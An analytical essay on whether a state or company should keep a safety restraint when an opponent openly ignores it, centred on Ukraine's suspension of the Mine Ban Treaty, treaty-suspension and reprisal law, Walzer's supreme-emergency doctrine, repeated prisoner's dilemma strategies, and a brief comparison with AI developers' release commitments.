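# Unilateral safety restraint when an opponent openly ignores the rule

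## What it means to keep a rule the other side ignores

States and companies sometimes limit themselves for the sake of safety. An army might give up a weapon that goes on killing civilians after the war, or an AI company might promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. Such a limit is fairly easy to defend while everyone keeps it. It is harder to defend under unilateral restraint, when one side keeps the limit and its opponent openly does not, either because the opponent breaks a rule it accepted or because it never accepted the rule. The restrained side then has to decide whether to keep the limit, drop it, or make it depend on what the opponent does.

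On 29 June 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian legislator and secretary of the parliament's national security committee, announced that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined the treaty and uses such mines extensively against Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Khomenko (2025), in *Ukraine Moves to Exit Anti-Personnel Landmine Ban Treaty*, quotes his argument for leaving: "We cannot remain constrained by agreements that our adversary ignores."

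The standard reply is that the mine ban protects civilians, not Russia. Mines do the most harm to people living near minefields, often the state's own population, according to The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*. Droege and Brehm (2025), two lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had already argued in *Anti-personnel mines* that humanitarian limits serve any government's interest even when an adversary ignores them, not least because they help protect its own civilians. Nine days before Kostenko spoke, the ICRC and the Red Cross federation warned in a joint statement (ICRC, 2025) that abandoning such rules because the adversary does not respect them leads to a downward spiral that harms civilians.

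These two arguments are compatible, because the ban could put Ukraine's army at a disadvantage and also protect mostly Ukrainians. The disagreement is about whether the treaty is a deal between armies, which lapses when one army ignores it, or a promise for the benefit of other people, who have not broken it.

### Three kinds of opponent

"Ignoring the rule" covers three different situations, and Kostenko's argument has a different force in each.

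Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it does not breach the treaty by doing what the treaty bans. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The general law of war still restricts Russia's use of mines, because it applies to every belligerent. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension*, counts at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine that Russia has used in Ukraine, and argues that this violated the separate prohibition on indiscriminate weapons. On that view, the adversary does break the rules, as Kostenko said, but it does not legally breach the Mine Ban Treaty.

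A party that breaks its word is a different case because it accepted the rule, other states relied on that, and they can hold the breach against it. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of using anti-personnel mines along their disputed border. Both are parties to the mine ban, and Cambodia denied the accusation, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Whether or not the charge is true, the denial matters because a government that denies a violation still treats the rule as valid. Other parties can appeal to that acceptance, which they could not do if the government had defected openly.

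In most AI competition, the rival is bound only by whatever its own country's laws require. A competing company has usually signed no agreement about, say, how much testing a model needs before release, and no general body of rules binds it as the law of war binds Russia.

The legal remedies depend on whether the rival agreed to the rule. When one party breaches a treaty, the breach can give the other parties a ground for suspending it. A rival that never signed has nothing to breach, and the restrained side has no treaty with it to suspend. The restrained side may therefore drop its limit whenever it likes, regardless of what the rival does.

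A threat to match the opponent could achieve different things depending on whether the opponent ever accepted the rule. The demand on a party that broke its word is clear, because the restrained side can ask it to return to what it accepted and promise to do the same. Asking a nonsignatory to comply is a new demand, and the restrained side usually knew who was outside the rule when it joined. Ukraine, for example, ratified the mine ban in 2005 with Russia outside, though it disputes that it could have foreseen this war. A restrained side and an unbound rival also share no text that defines a violation, so the restrained side would have to write one specifying which rivals count, what conduct would release it from the rule, and what evidence it would accept.

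### The four treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in 1999. In Article 1, as reproduced by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, obtain, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so the ban does not cover mines against vehicles or charges that a soldier fires by cable or radio. The treaty had 162 parties in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), after Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew and Ukraine declared a suspension. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts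 that the United States argued it still needed the weapons on the Korean peninsula.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 2010, follows the same pattern. A cluster munition scatters explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, many of which fail to explode on impact and then act like mines. The convention bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. It also bans helping anyone else do so, which is awkward for parties whose military allies haven't joined. A background paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists 112 parties, 12 states that have signed without ratifying, and one withdrawal, Lithuania's. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not parties (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions*, 2025). Neither are China and India, which are among the 18 states that produce the weapon or reserve the right to,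 along with the NATO members Greece, Poland, Romania and Türkiye (Humanity & Inclusion, *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban*, 2026). Unlike the ban on mines, this rule was never accepted by Ukraine, or by Russia, so the treaty restrains neither side in their war.

The older 1925 Geneva Protocol rests on a different principle. It bans the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods, but not making or storing them, and its parties accepted this duty only "as between themselves". Zanders (2026) concludes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that if one belligerent violates the Protocol, another party to the conflict may retaliate with the same weapons, and that the Protocol does not restrain a party at all against an enemy that never joined. Many governments added reservations making both points explicit. Kostenko's argument would therefore have been a fair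 statement of the law under the Protocol as its parties originally wrote it.

Every major power is now a party to the Protocol, though the United States stayed out for half a century. Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (1969) describes how the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry fought it in the 1920s, and how Senator Wadsworth, who led the opposition, argued that states would abandon it in wartime anyway. The Dutch government's treaty database shows that the United States ratified in 1975 and lists Russia, China and India as parties. Zanders counted 146 parties in April 2025, and Honduras and Andorra have joined since. Most governments and scholars now think the ban on use has become customary law, which applies to states whether or not they joined.

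The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dropped the reciprocal condition. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and each state separately commits "never under any circumstances" to do so. A violation by anyone else, whether or not they are a party, does not release it. The 1972 convention on biological weapons works the same way, and most states have withdrawn their old reservations to the Geneva Protocol to avoid a contradiction. The United States, Russia, China and India are all parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed. When states wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, they had models for both conditional and unconditional rules, and they chose the unconditional one. According to Human Rights Watch, they took the phrase "under any circumstances" verbatim from the Chemical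 Weapons Convention.

### Lawful ways out

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty permanently by the procedure it lays down. Where a treaty has no such procedure, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice and a full explanation of the reasons. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The five states on or near Russia's border could leave because they were at peace. Withdrawal therefore cannot take effect during a war, just when an opponent's conduct makes a state want to leave. Droege and Brehm read this as a deliberate choice by drafters who rejected the idea that war could justify giving up the ban. Even after a valid withdrawal, a state must still do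 whatever general international law already required of it.

Suspension means ceasing to apply a treaty for a time while remaining a party, and meanwhile doing nothing to obstruct its resumption. A state may do this only on a ground in the treaty itself or in the Vienna Convention. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, goes through the grounds in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026):

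- agreement among the parties, or in some cases among only some of them
- a later treaty on the same subject
- a material breach by another party
- temporary impossibility of performance
- a fundamental change of circumstances
- under certain conditions, the breaking-off of diplomatic relations

An enemy's refusal to join is not one of the listed grounds. A state that does have a ground must still notify the other parties, explain its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

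A belligerent reprisal leaves the treaty in force. It is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits in war to make its enemy stop breaking the law. That purpose distinguishes it from revenge and means it should end once the enemy complies. A reprisal against a state that has not signed the treaty is at least conceivable, because that state may have violated the general law of war. But a treaty can rule out reprisals, and Droege and Brehm hold that the mine ban does, whether or not the adversary uses mines and however dire the defender's situation.

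### Article 60 and its exception

The ground for suspension closest to Kostenko's reasoning is breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention governs. If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Vienna Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

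With many parties this gets more complicated, because one state's breach should not automatically cancel what all the others promised each other. Article 60 therefore divides up the remedy:

- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty, but only between itself and the defaulting state.
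- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state that rearms threatens all the others at once.

Under paragraph 5, none of these remedies applies to provisions for "the protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties, particularly bans on reprisals against the people such treaties protect. The likely reason is that suspending these rules would make prisoners or farmers, who have breached nothing, suffer for a government's conduct.

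Ukraine could not have used Article 60, because Russia is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty and so has not breached it. Ukraine seems not to have tried, relying instead on a change of circumstances. Even if Russia were a party, Kolb thinks paragraph 5 would "probably" preclude suspension. The hedge seems right, since Kolb regards the treaty as primarily a disarmament treaty, and as partly a humanitarian one because it bans use. One could argue that a duty not to stockpile mines protects people less directly than a duty not to lay them, and so is less protected by paragraph 5. Ukraine's case does not test that argument, because Russia is outside the treaty.

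### What counts as a constraint in AI

Some AI constraints limit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Through national policy, without a treaty, a state might require human approval for every strike, forbid these weapons from targeting people, or restrict where and for how long they operate. Kostenko's complaint applies here too, because an opponent that skips the approval step may react faster. But the law of war still binds both sides, so this opponent is more like Russia in its use of mines than like a rival bound by no rules.

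The other sort is a promise by a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, for instance against theft of the model or its use in building weapons. Anthropic and some of its competitors have published such promises as company policy. Legally, these are much weaker than a treaty because the company can rewrite its own policy. Unless it has arranged otherwise, it doesn't have to give notice, and no other party has standing to object. Some promises are competitor-contingent, meaning they apply only under stated conditions about rivals. These resemble the Geneva Protocol's "as between themselves" wording.

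The reply to Kostenko about landmines does not automatically carry over to AI. If Ukraine does not lay a mine, no Ukrainian farmer can step on it, however many Russia lays elsewhere. When an AI company holds back a model, it may protect the public much less if a rival releases an equally dangerous one the next month. Holding the model back still avoids adding a second source of harm and might ease the pressure on others to hurry.

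### Where the positions divide

There are broadly three positions on what the restrained side should do. The first is to keep the rule whatever the opponent does, because the people it protects have done nothing to forfeit that protection. The second is to match the opponent, because unconditional restraint rewards whoever breaks the rule. The third is to judge each rule by whom it protects and what the state loses by keeping it. On this view, a state might rightly keep one rule unconditionally while making another depend on the same enemy's compliance.

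Much of the disagreement is about what a side loses by practising restraint, whether restraint changes the opponent's behavior or retaliation does that better, and how one side's departure affects the rule for everyone who still keeps it.

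## The case for keeping the rule whatever the opponent does

The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and several governments hold that a state should keep a humanitarian rule even when its enemy does not. Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland sent the UN objections to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban, and France sent a related communication, according to Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law from Challenges to Mine Ban* (2025). Human Rights Watch condemns Russia's mine-laying and concedes that Ukraine faces an existential threat, but argues that neither releases Ukraine from the ban.

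Four arguments support keeping the rule whatever the opponent does, but some prove more than others. The one about false accusations is fairly weak against an opponent that defects openly.

### The people at risk did not commit the wrong

The central argument concerns the people to whom a state owes the duty. It has three premises:

1. The rule protects individual people, and the enemy government benefits from it only secondarily, if at all.
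2. People can lose that protection only through something they do themselves.
3. They did not commit the enemy government's violation.

The violation therefore leaves the duty to them as it was.

Early in the Second World War, Winston Churchill, then head of the Royal Navy, made a complaint much like Kostenko's. He wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore, and he complained that Germany profited from "tearing up all laws" and profited again by sheltering behind its opponents' respect for law. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) replies that the laws of neutrality exist mainly to save the lives of neutral citizens, and that Germany benefited from them only because Norway did. He argues that even a just cause could not give Britain the right to put Norwegian lives at risk. The British laid the mines on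 8 April 1940. Germany, which had followed British planning for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

### A rule for wartime has to survive war

A rule about weapons matters most in wartime, when armies are tempted to use them. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2024 that humanitarian law "is made for humanity's darkest days". An enemy who fights without limits is a common risk of war. If a state may drop the rule whenever it faces such an enemy, the rule binds the state mainly when the state has little reason to break it.

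Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic apply this to Ukraine. Ukraine joined a treaty that allows no reservations and applies in any armed conflict, regardless of who started it. It may not have expected an invasion on this scale, but it could have foreseen some war when it accepted the ban "under any circumstances". The treaty's other members took a similar view when they met in December 2025. A representative of the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, quoted in *States Parties Affirm*, said that accepting a suspension "would have opened a back door" for states to drop their obligations in wartime.

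This argument shows that war alone cannot release a state from a weapons rule, but not quite that an enemy's violation can't. The Geneva Protocol was also a rule for wartime, and its original terms allowed a state to answer gas with gas. It still constrained states, because it forbade them to use gas first. So the argument is strong for treaties whose drafters chose unconditional wording, but it doesn't establish that every weapons rule should be unconditional.

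### Accusations, true or false

If a rule lapsed as soon as one side violated it, each government would decide for itself whether the enemy's conduct had released it from the rule. Belligerents accuse each other constantly, and usually no neutral body can settle the facts during the fighting. The rule would probably not outlast the first plausible accusation, even a false one. The British military manual of 1958 guarded against this by denying that an enemy's "suspected or ascertained" violation freed a belligerent from the laws of war altogether, although it still allowed reprisals.

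The history of reprisals gives this worry some support. Armies have too often used them as "a convenient cloak for disregarding the laws of war", as the UN War Crimes Commission put it (quoted in Lindsay Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*). If accusing Cambodia had been enough to release Thailand from the mine ban, both armies might now be laying mines because of a disputed charge.

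This difficulty is much smaller when the opponent breaks the rule openly. Russia's use of mines is well documented, so Ukraine did not need to rely on a doubtful report. A treaty could also require a neutral finding of a violation before releasing any party from its obligations. The remaining concern is that a government with a much weaker case could cite Ukraine's justification as a precedent.

### What an army does to itself

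An army may also have reasons for restraint that concern its own character. In *The End of Reciprocity*, the legal scholar Mark Osiel asks why the United States should have limited its treatment of captured al-Qaeda members when al-Qaeda rejected every limit. Osiel thinks the two usual approaches to this question favour retaliation. The first is that fairness means equal burdens, so one side's violation frees the other from the rule. The second is that restraint works by tit-for-tat, so it makes sense only with an opponent who will respond in kind, and al-Qaeda would not.

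Osiel finds a better basis in military honour. He argues, roughly, that soldiers' self-respect depends partly on the limits they keep, and that breaking a limit is their own act whatever provoked it. An army that drops its limits therefore damages its identity, and plausibly its discipline too, since it has trained its soldiers to treat those limits as part of the job. The US military's senior lawyers argued along these lines to Congress in 2006, appealing to "who we are" in defending full adherence to the Geneva Conventions.

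George Washington provides an older example from the American Revolutionary War. More Americans died in British custody than on the battlefield, and Washington told the British commander that he intended to retaliate. He then ordered the officers holding 221 British prisoners from the battle of Princeton to treat them humanely. This is an imperfect example of unilateral restraint, because Washington kept the threat of reprisal even though he chose not to carry it out.

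Osiel adds a reason of self-interest, which he calls diffuse reciprocity. A state at war also deals with many states besides its enemy, and their confidence in the legal system will be useful to it later. It can therefore gain from restraint even if its enemy never returns it. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that states limit themselves because they benefit when others do the same. So even defenders of unconditional rules rely on reciprocity to some extent, and reject it only as a bargain with the immediate opponent.

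Honour probably supports some rules more strongly than others. Torturing a prisoner degrades the soldiers who do it in a way that laying a minefield in front of their own town may not. Restraint also depends on people with the standing to insist on it, such as military lawyers. Osiel recounts that Dick Cheney tried to curtail their independence as defense secretary in the early 1990s and again as vice president. Osiel also doesn't want the law to be unconditional throughout. In *The End of Reciprocity*, he finds the law incoherent on the subject but right to reject both perfect reciprocity and no reciprocity at all.

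### The "you did it too" defence in court

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used the argument about innocent people in its judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000). In April 1993 Croat forces attacked Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia, and massacred Muslim inhabitants. The tribunal tried six men over the attack. Their lawyers suggested that Muslim forces had done similar things to Croats, and one lawyer gave a witness a list of villages from which Muslims had allegedly expelled Croats. Lawyers call this defence *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

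The judges rejected the defence on precedent and on principle. Courts had refused it in the trials after the Second World War. In the High Command trial of 1948, an American military tribunal held that an accused does not clear himself by showing that someone else committed a similar crime. The defence also treats humanitarian law as an exchange between two sides, but in the ICTY's view most of that law consists of unconditional duties. A commercial treaty can depend on mutual performance because it serves the interests of the states that sign it. Humanitarian rules mainly benefit individuals as human beings, so one state's duty cannot depend on another's compliance. The judges compared this to Kant's view that a person should fulfil an obligation whether or not others do. Even proof of Muslim attacks on Croats could not have justified the attack on Ahmići.

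The ruling on reprisals, which are meant to make the enemy return to the law, was more controversial. The judges objected that reprisals usually harm people who had no part in the original crime and who may share only a nationality and a government with those who committed it. They also thought reprisals were less necessary than before because courts had begun to punish war crimes.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits reprisals against civilians, and both Croatia and Bosnia had ratified it. The judges could have relied on the Protocol alone, but they also held that the prohibition had become customary law and bound states outside the Protocol, including the United States, India and Israel. They admitted that state practice did not consistently support this, and relied instead on what states had said they believed and on "the demands of humanity".

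Critics attacked that step, and much of the criticism seems fair. The British government's manual on the law of armed conflict calls the reasoning unconvincing and contrary to most state practice. Moir agrees that joining a treaty does not show that a state thinks the same rule would bind it without the treaty. The Red Cross committee's statements, which the judges also cited, are not state practice, and the committee finds it difficult to conclude that a customary ban on such reprisals has formed. Christopher Ford's *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* (2021) argues that anyone who claims a new rule must prove it, and that the United States never withdrew its objection to this one.

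Moir nevertheless thinks the ban on reprisals against civilians is now more likely than not to be customary law. The Protocol has 174 parties, and only Britain has entered an unequivocal reservation to the ban. Germany and Egypt made vaguer declarations when they joined, but have since taken positions that accept the ban as general law. But Britain and the United States have objected so consistently that the ban may still not bind them.

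The rejection of *tu quoque* is therefore well established, while a few important states still dispute the wider ban on reprisals. Neither ruling directly settles a case like Ukraine's, because the judges were dealing with an attack on the inhabitants of a village, which is much worse than using mines to stop enemy infantry.

### When the restrained side's own people pay

The argument about innocent people can also be made against restraint, because Ukrainian soldiers and villagers did not start the war either. If a limit on weapons leads to a lost position, the government has protected some innocent people at the expense of others, for whom it has a special responsibility. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Osiel quotes, found it "impossible to visualize" a war in which rules bound only one side and benefited only the other. Restraint also creates moral hazard, since an enemy who expects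 it can break the rules knowing that its own people will not suffer as a result.

One response is that the two duties don't conflict, because mines end up harming the people they were meant to protect, as the ICRC argues. This helps if mines have little military value, or if they eventually harm more residents than they save. But it is a factual claim about one weapon, so it doesn't cover a weapon that works well and harms civilians only on the other side.

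The moral response is that a government may not do just anything to innocent people to save its own. Walzer notes that we accept this in ordinary life, where someone acting in self-defence may attack the attacker but not a bystander. He goes further for soldiers, who he holds must accept some additional risk to spare civilians. This seems right for moderate risks. It is harder to accept when restraint would probably destroy the community that practises it, and Walzer allows an exception in that case.

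### Supreme emergency

Walzer calls the exception a supreme emergency and sets two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The danger is imminent, and no other means of fighting and winning remain.
- The danger is of "an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Ordinary military defeat does not qualify.

Walzer argues that political leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but they cannot sacrifice their countrymen. He extends the exception to a threat against a single nation, though "not without hesitation and worry".

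Walzer's example is the British decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. France had fallen, Nazi armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that just one-third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. In practice, the bombers could hit nothing much smaller than a city. Walzer describes the choice as wagering a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. He thinks Britain could justifiably make that wager if it had no other way to avoid defeat.

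The permission did not last long, because by the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill acknowledged that there were now other ways to win. The bombing continued anyway. In all, it killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. Walzer considers those later killings unjustified. He argues that even the earlier victims kept their rights, so the earlier bombing was a crime that leaders had to commit and for which they remained guilty.

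Germany's own bombing of cities plays almost no part in this justification. Walzer considers the argument that the raids were reprisals for the Blitz and calls it a bad one. A supreme emergency depends on what defeat would bring and whether there is another way to prevent it. Whether the enemy keeps the rules does not determine whether a state meets these conditions. So the exception does not support Kostenko's claim that a state may drop a limit because its adversary ignores it.

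The obvious objection to a supreme emergency exception is that every belligerent will believe it qualifies. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Alex Bellamy (2004) points out that Serb leaders in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to the massacre and expulsion of Serbs. Bellamy does not find that argument very plausible, but thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. The doctrine makes civilians' rights depend on how frightened their enemies are. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the related question of whether the exception must be neutral, so that one's enemies could invoke it too.

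Bellamy also denies that Britain faced the choice Walzer describes. British air commanders had favoured attacks on cities and civilian morale since 1918, so in 1940 they had a force built for that purpose and few alternatives. John Slessor, a British officer, had proposed attacking supply lines and supporting ground troops in lectures he gave in the early 1930s. The US air force used similar methods to great effect before the Normandy landings. City bombing also seems to have achieved little, since German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942. Bellamy argues that an air force that had ruled out attacks on civilians beforehand would have developed other options. Its leaders could still have accepted greater risks to civilians in an emergency, provided they aimed at military targets.

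Walzer recognizes that the exception could be abused, so he urges "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric" and notes that Churchill was already speaking of a supreme emergency in 1939, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. William Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the doctrine as tightly limited. It is on paper, but in Walzer's main example Churchill declared the emergency too early and kept bombing cities for years after it had ended, which suggests that the limits would not restrain a government judging its own case. That is a good reason to keep the exception out of treaties, even if Walzer is right about 1940.

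Ukraine could seriously claim to meet the condition on the kind of danger. It would have more trouble showing that it has no other means, because the ban still allows anti-vehicle mines and command-fired charges. But laying mines against soldiers is a much smaller wrong than bombing cities, so it might need a less extreme justification.

### Bystanders, enemy soldiers and the user

The case for unconditional restraint is strongest when a limit protects bystanders. In *High-level Statement by Mr. Gilles Carbonnier*, Gilles Carbonnier (2025), vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said the mine ban is based on the distinction between civilians and combatants. A mine can injure anyone who sets it off, including a child born after the war, who cannot have forfeited protection through an enemy's conduct.

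The arguments for keeping the rule are weaker when it protects only enemy combatants, as with a ban on a weapon that causes soldiers needless suffering. Those soldiers are fighting, and their side may be gaining from its own violations. The law has often reflected this difference. The US Army's 1956 manual ruled out reprisals against prisoners and other protected persons, but allowed the use of an otherwise forbidden weapon against enemy troops if the enemy deliberately mistreated prisoners. Moir finds that treaty law still leaves room for reprisals of that kind, except with weapons that a treaty bans under any circumstances, such as chemical weapons. But a conscript did not choose his government's methods, so he has some claim to restraint even while he fights. Once captured, he is no longer a threat, and his claim is about as strong as a civilian's. States prohibited reprisals against prisoners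 of war as early as 1929.

Some limits protect only the user. For instance, an army might restrict a weapon because it endangers the army's own crews. If an enemy's conduct makes the weapon more valuable, the army can accept more risk to those crews without wronging anyone on the other side. Duties to bystanders and the worry about false accusations are almost irrelevant to that decision.

Mines that Ukraine lays on its own land fall somewhere between these cases. The civilians at risk are bystanders, but most are Ukrainian citizens, and an elected government can arguably accept a danger on their behalf to keep an invader out. This argument is reasonable and weakens the comparison with Norway, whose citizens had no say in Churchill's plan. It does not fully answer the objection, because the people who later step on the mines may never have agreed to the risk, and some will be too young to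 have been asked.

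## The case for matching the opponent

The soldiers endangered by a one-sided limit may not have agreed to it. A Ukrainian conscript who holds a trench without anti-personnel mines, against an army that uses them, is in more danger because of a treaty that Ukraine ratified when he may have been a child. Soldiers on both sides would share the burden if both armies kept the limit. It seems unfair to soldiers like him that they carry all of it while the enemy's soldiers benefit.

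Matching also reduces the moral hazard of one-sided restraint. If the restrained side drops the limit for as long as the opponent ignores it, the opponent no longer gains an advantage by violating it and can regain protection by complying. Abraham Sofaer, the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1987 that renouncing even the option of retaliation "removes a significant deterrent" (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* (2025)).

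### Ten rounds against a violator

Game theorists study this incentive with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two sides choose whether to keep a limit or break it, and neither knows what the other is about to do. These are the usual payoffs, with the restrained side's score first:

| | Opponent keeps the limit | Opponent breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained side keeps it | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
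| Restrained side breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side scores higher by breaking the limit, whatever its opponent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the opponent keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent breaks it. But if both sides reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. In a single round, neither can do anything about this. Over many rounds, a side can make its next move depend on the opponent's last one. The simplest way is tit-for-tat: keep the limit in the first round, then copy the opponent's last move.

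Suppose the opponent breaks the limit in all ten rounds. Unconditional restraint earns 0 and gives the opponent 50. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of 9, while the opponent gets 14. Two tit-for-tat players never break the limit, so they earn 30 each.

Matching therefore saves the restrained side a fairly modest 9 points, but it has a larger effect on the opponent. By cheating, the opponent earns 50 points against unconditional restraint, more than the 30 it would earn by cooperating, but only 14 against tit-for-tat.

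The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played this game against each other, and described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit-for-tat won both, even though entrants in the second knew the results of the first. It won by doing well with programs willing to cooperate and losing little to the others. It never outscored its opponent in a match, because it never broke the limit more often than the opponent did.

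An army should be somewhat cautious about the result, since it mostly wants to do better than its enemy. The game fits matters where both sides gain from restraint, such as the treatment of prisoners, better than a fight over ground.

### When a threat is enough

Ideally the threat of retaliation makes the opponent respect the limit, so the restrained side never has to carry it out. The harshest threat is to abandon the limit forever after a single violation. Whether it works depends on how likely the two sides are to meet again.

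Let p be the chance that another round follows the current one. If both sides always keep the limit, each can expect 3 + 3p + 3p² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A side that breaks the limit gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in total. Keeping the limit is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which gives p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A side that cheats gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so the threat works if the sides can expect at least one more round.

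Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it sustains cooperation only if the game is expected to last longer. An opponent could break the limit every other round and collect 5, 0, 5, 0, which beats steady cooperation unless p is at least two-thirds. If both sides know which round is the last, neither threat works in theory. Nobody can punish a violation in the final round, so both sides cheat then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A government that expects to win or collapse within weeks is in roughly this position.

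The threat also has to be believable. A state that has promised "never under any circumstances" to use a weapon can't credibly threaten to use it while it intends to keep its word. This is a disadvantage of unconditional treaties, at least where fear of retaliation would have restrained the opponent. It matters less when the opponent already uses the weapon and plans to continue.

### One misread move

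Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have kept the limit for several rounds, and then A wrongly concludes that B has broken it. A retaliates in the next round. B sees an unprovoked violation and retaliates in the round after that. By then A is copying B's last peaceful move, so the two sides take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

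Another mistake might end the cycle or leave both sides violating the rule constantly. Over a long enough run, even very rare errors bring each player's average payoff down to 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

More forgiving strategies repair much of this damage. *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, 1992) studied a generous version that sometimes answers a violation with cooperation. With these payoffs, it can forgive up to one violation in three. At that rate, a single violation gains 2 points but loses 3 to retaliation two-thirds of the time, so cheating gains nothing on average. A misreading then leads to about two retaliations before cooperation resumes, rather than an endless series. The generous version does worse against a constant violator, scoring about 6 points over ten rounds instead of 9.

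Another repair is contrition, which Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A contrite player that breaks the limit by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. Contrition works when a side knows it made a mistake, but not when the opponent has misread a lawful act.

Disagreement about the rules can have the same effect as a misreading. The ICRC's history of reprisals in the First World War describes a dispute over captured medical staff, whom each side had to send home once it no longer needed them. In autumn 1914 France accused Germany of holding French staff unlawfully. Germany replied that it needed the doctors to treat its prisoners, who outnumbered France's, and that it was also retaliating because Russia and Britain had detained German staff. France then held German staff, arguing that Germany had broken the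 law first. The two sides sent some people home in spring 1915, but the exchanges soon stalled and did not resume smoothly until summer 1917.

### How the law permits retaliation

The law of war allows a limited form of matching through the belligerent reprisal. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, goes through the conditions in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023). They apply only in wars between states:

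1. The enemy must already have committed a serious violation of the law of war, and the state must have checked the facts carefully. It can't act in anticipation or in response to a lawful attack. In January 2023 Russia described a missile strike on Ukrainian troops as revenge for an attack on its own troops. That was not a reprisal, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets anyway.
2. The state must have no other way to stop the violations. It should normally try protests and lawful pressure first.
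3. It must warn the enemy, so that the enemy has a chance to stop.
4. The response must be in proportion to the violation, though it need not break the same rule. In one extreme case, German forces killed 2,100 Jews in supposed reprisal for the deaths of 21 soldiers.
5. The decision must come from the highest level of government. Local commanders can't make it.
6. The reprisal must end as soon as the enemy complies.

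This is roughly tit-for-tat with safeguards. The inquiry and the warning make a state less likely to retaliate because of a mistake, and the last condition gives the enemy a way back to mutual restraint. Courts have enforced the conditions. Milan Martić, a leader of the breakaway Serbs in Croatia, ordered the shelling of Zagreb with cluster munitions in May 1995 and later suggested at his trial that it might have been a reprisal. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this because the shelling was not a last resort and he had given no formal warning, according to Stuart Casey-Maslen in Articles of War's *Belligerent Reprisals Series* (2025).

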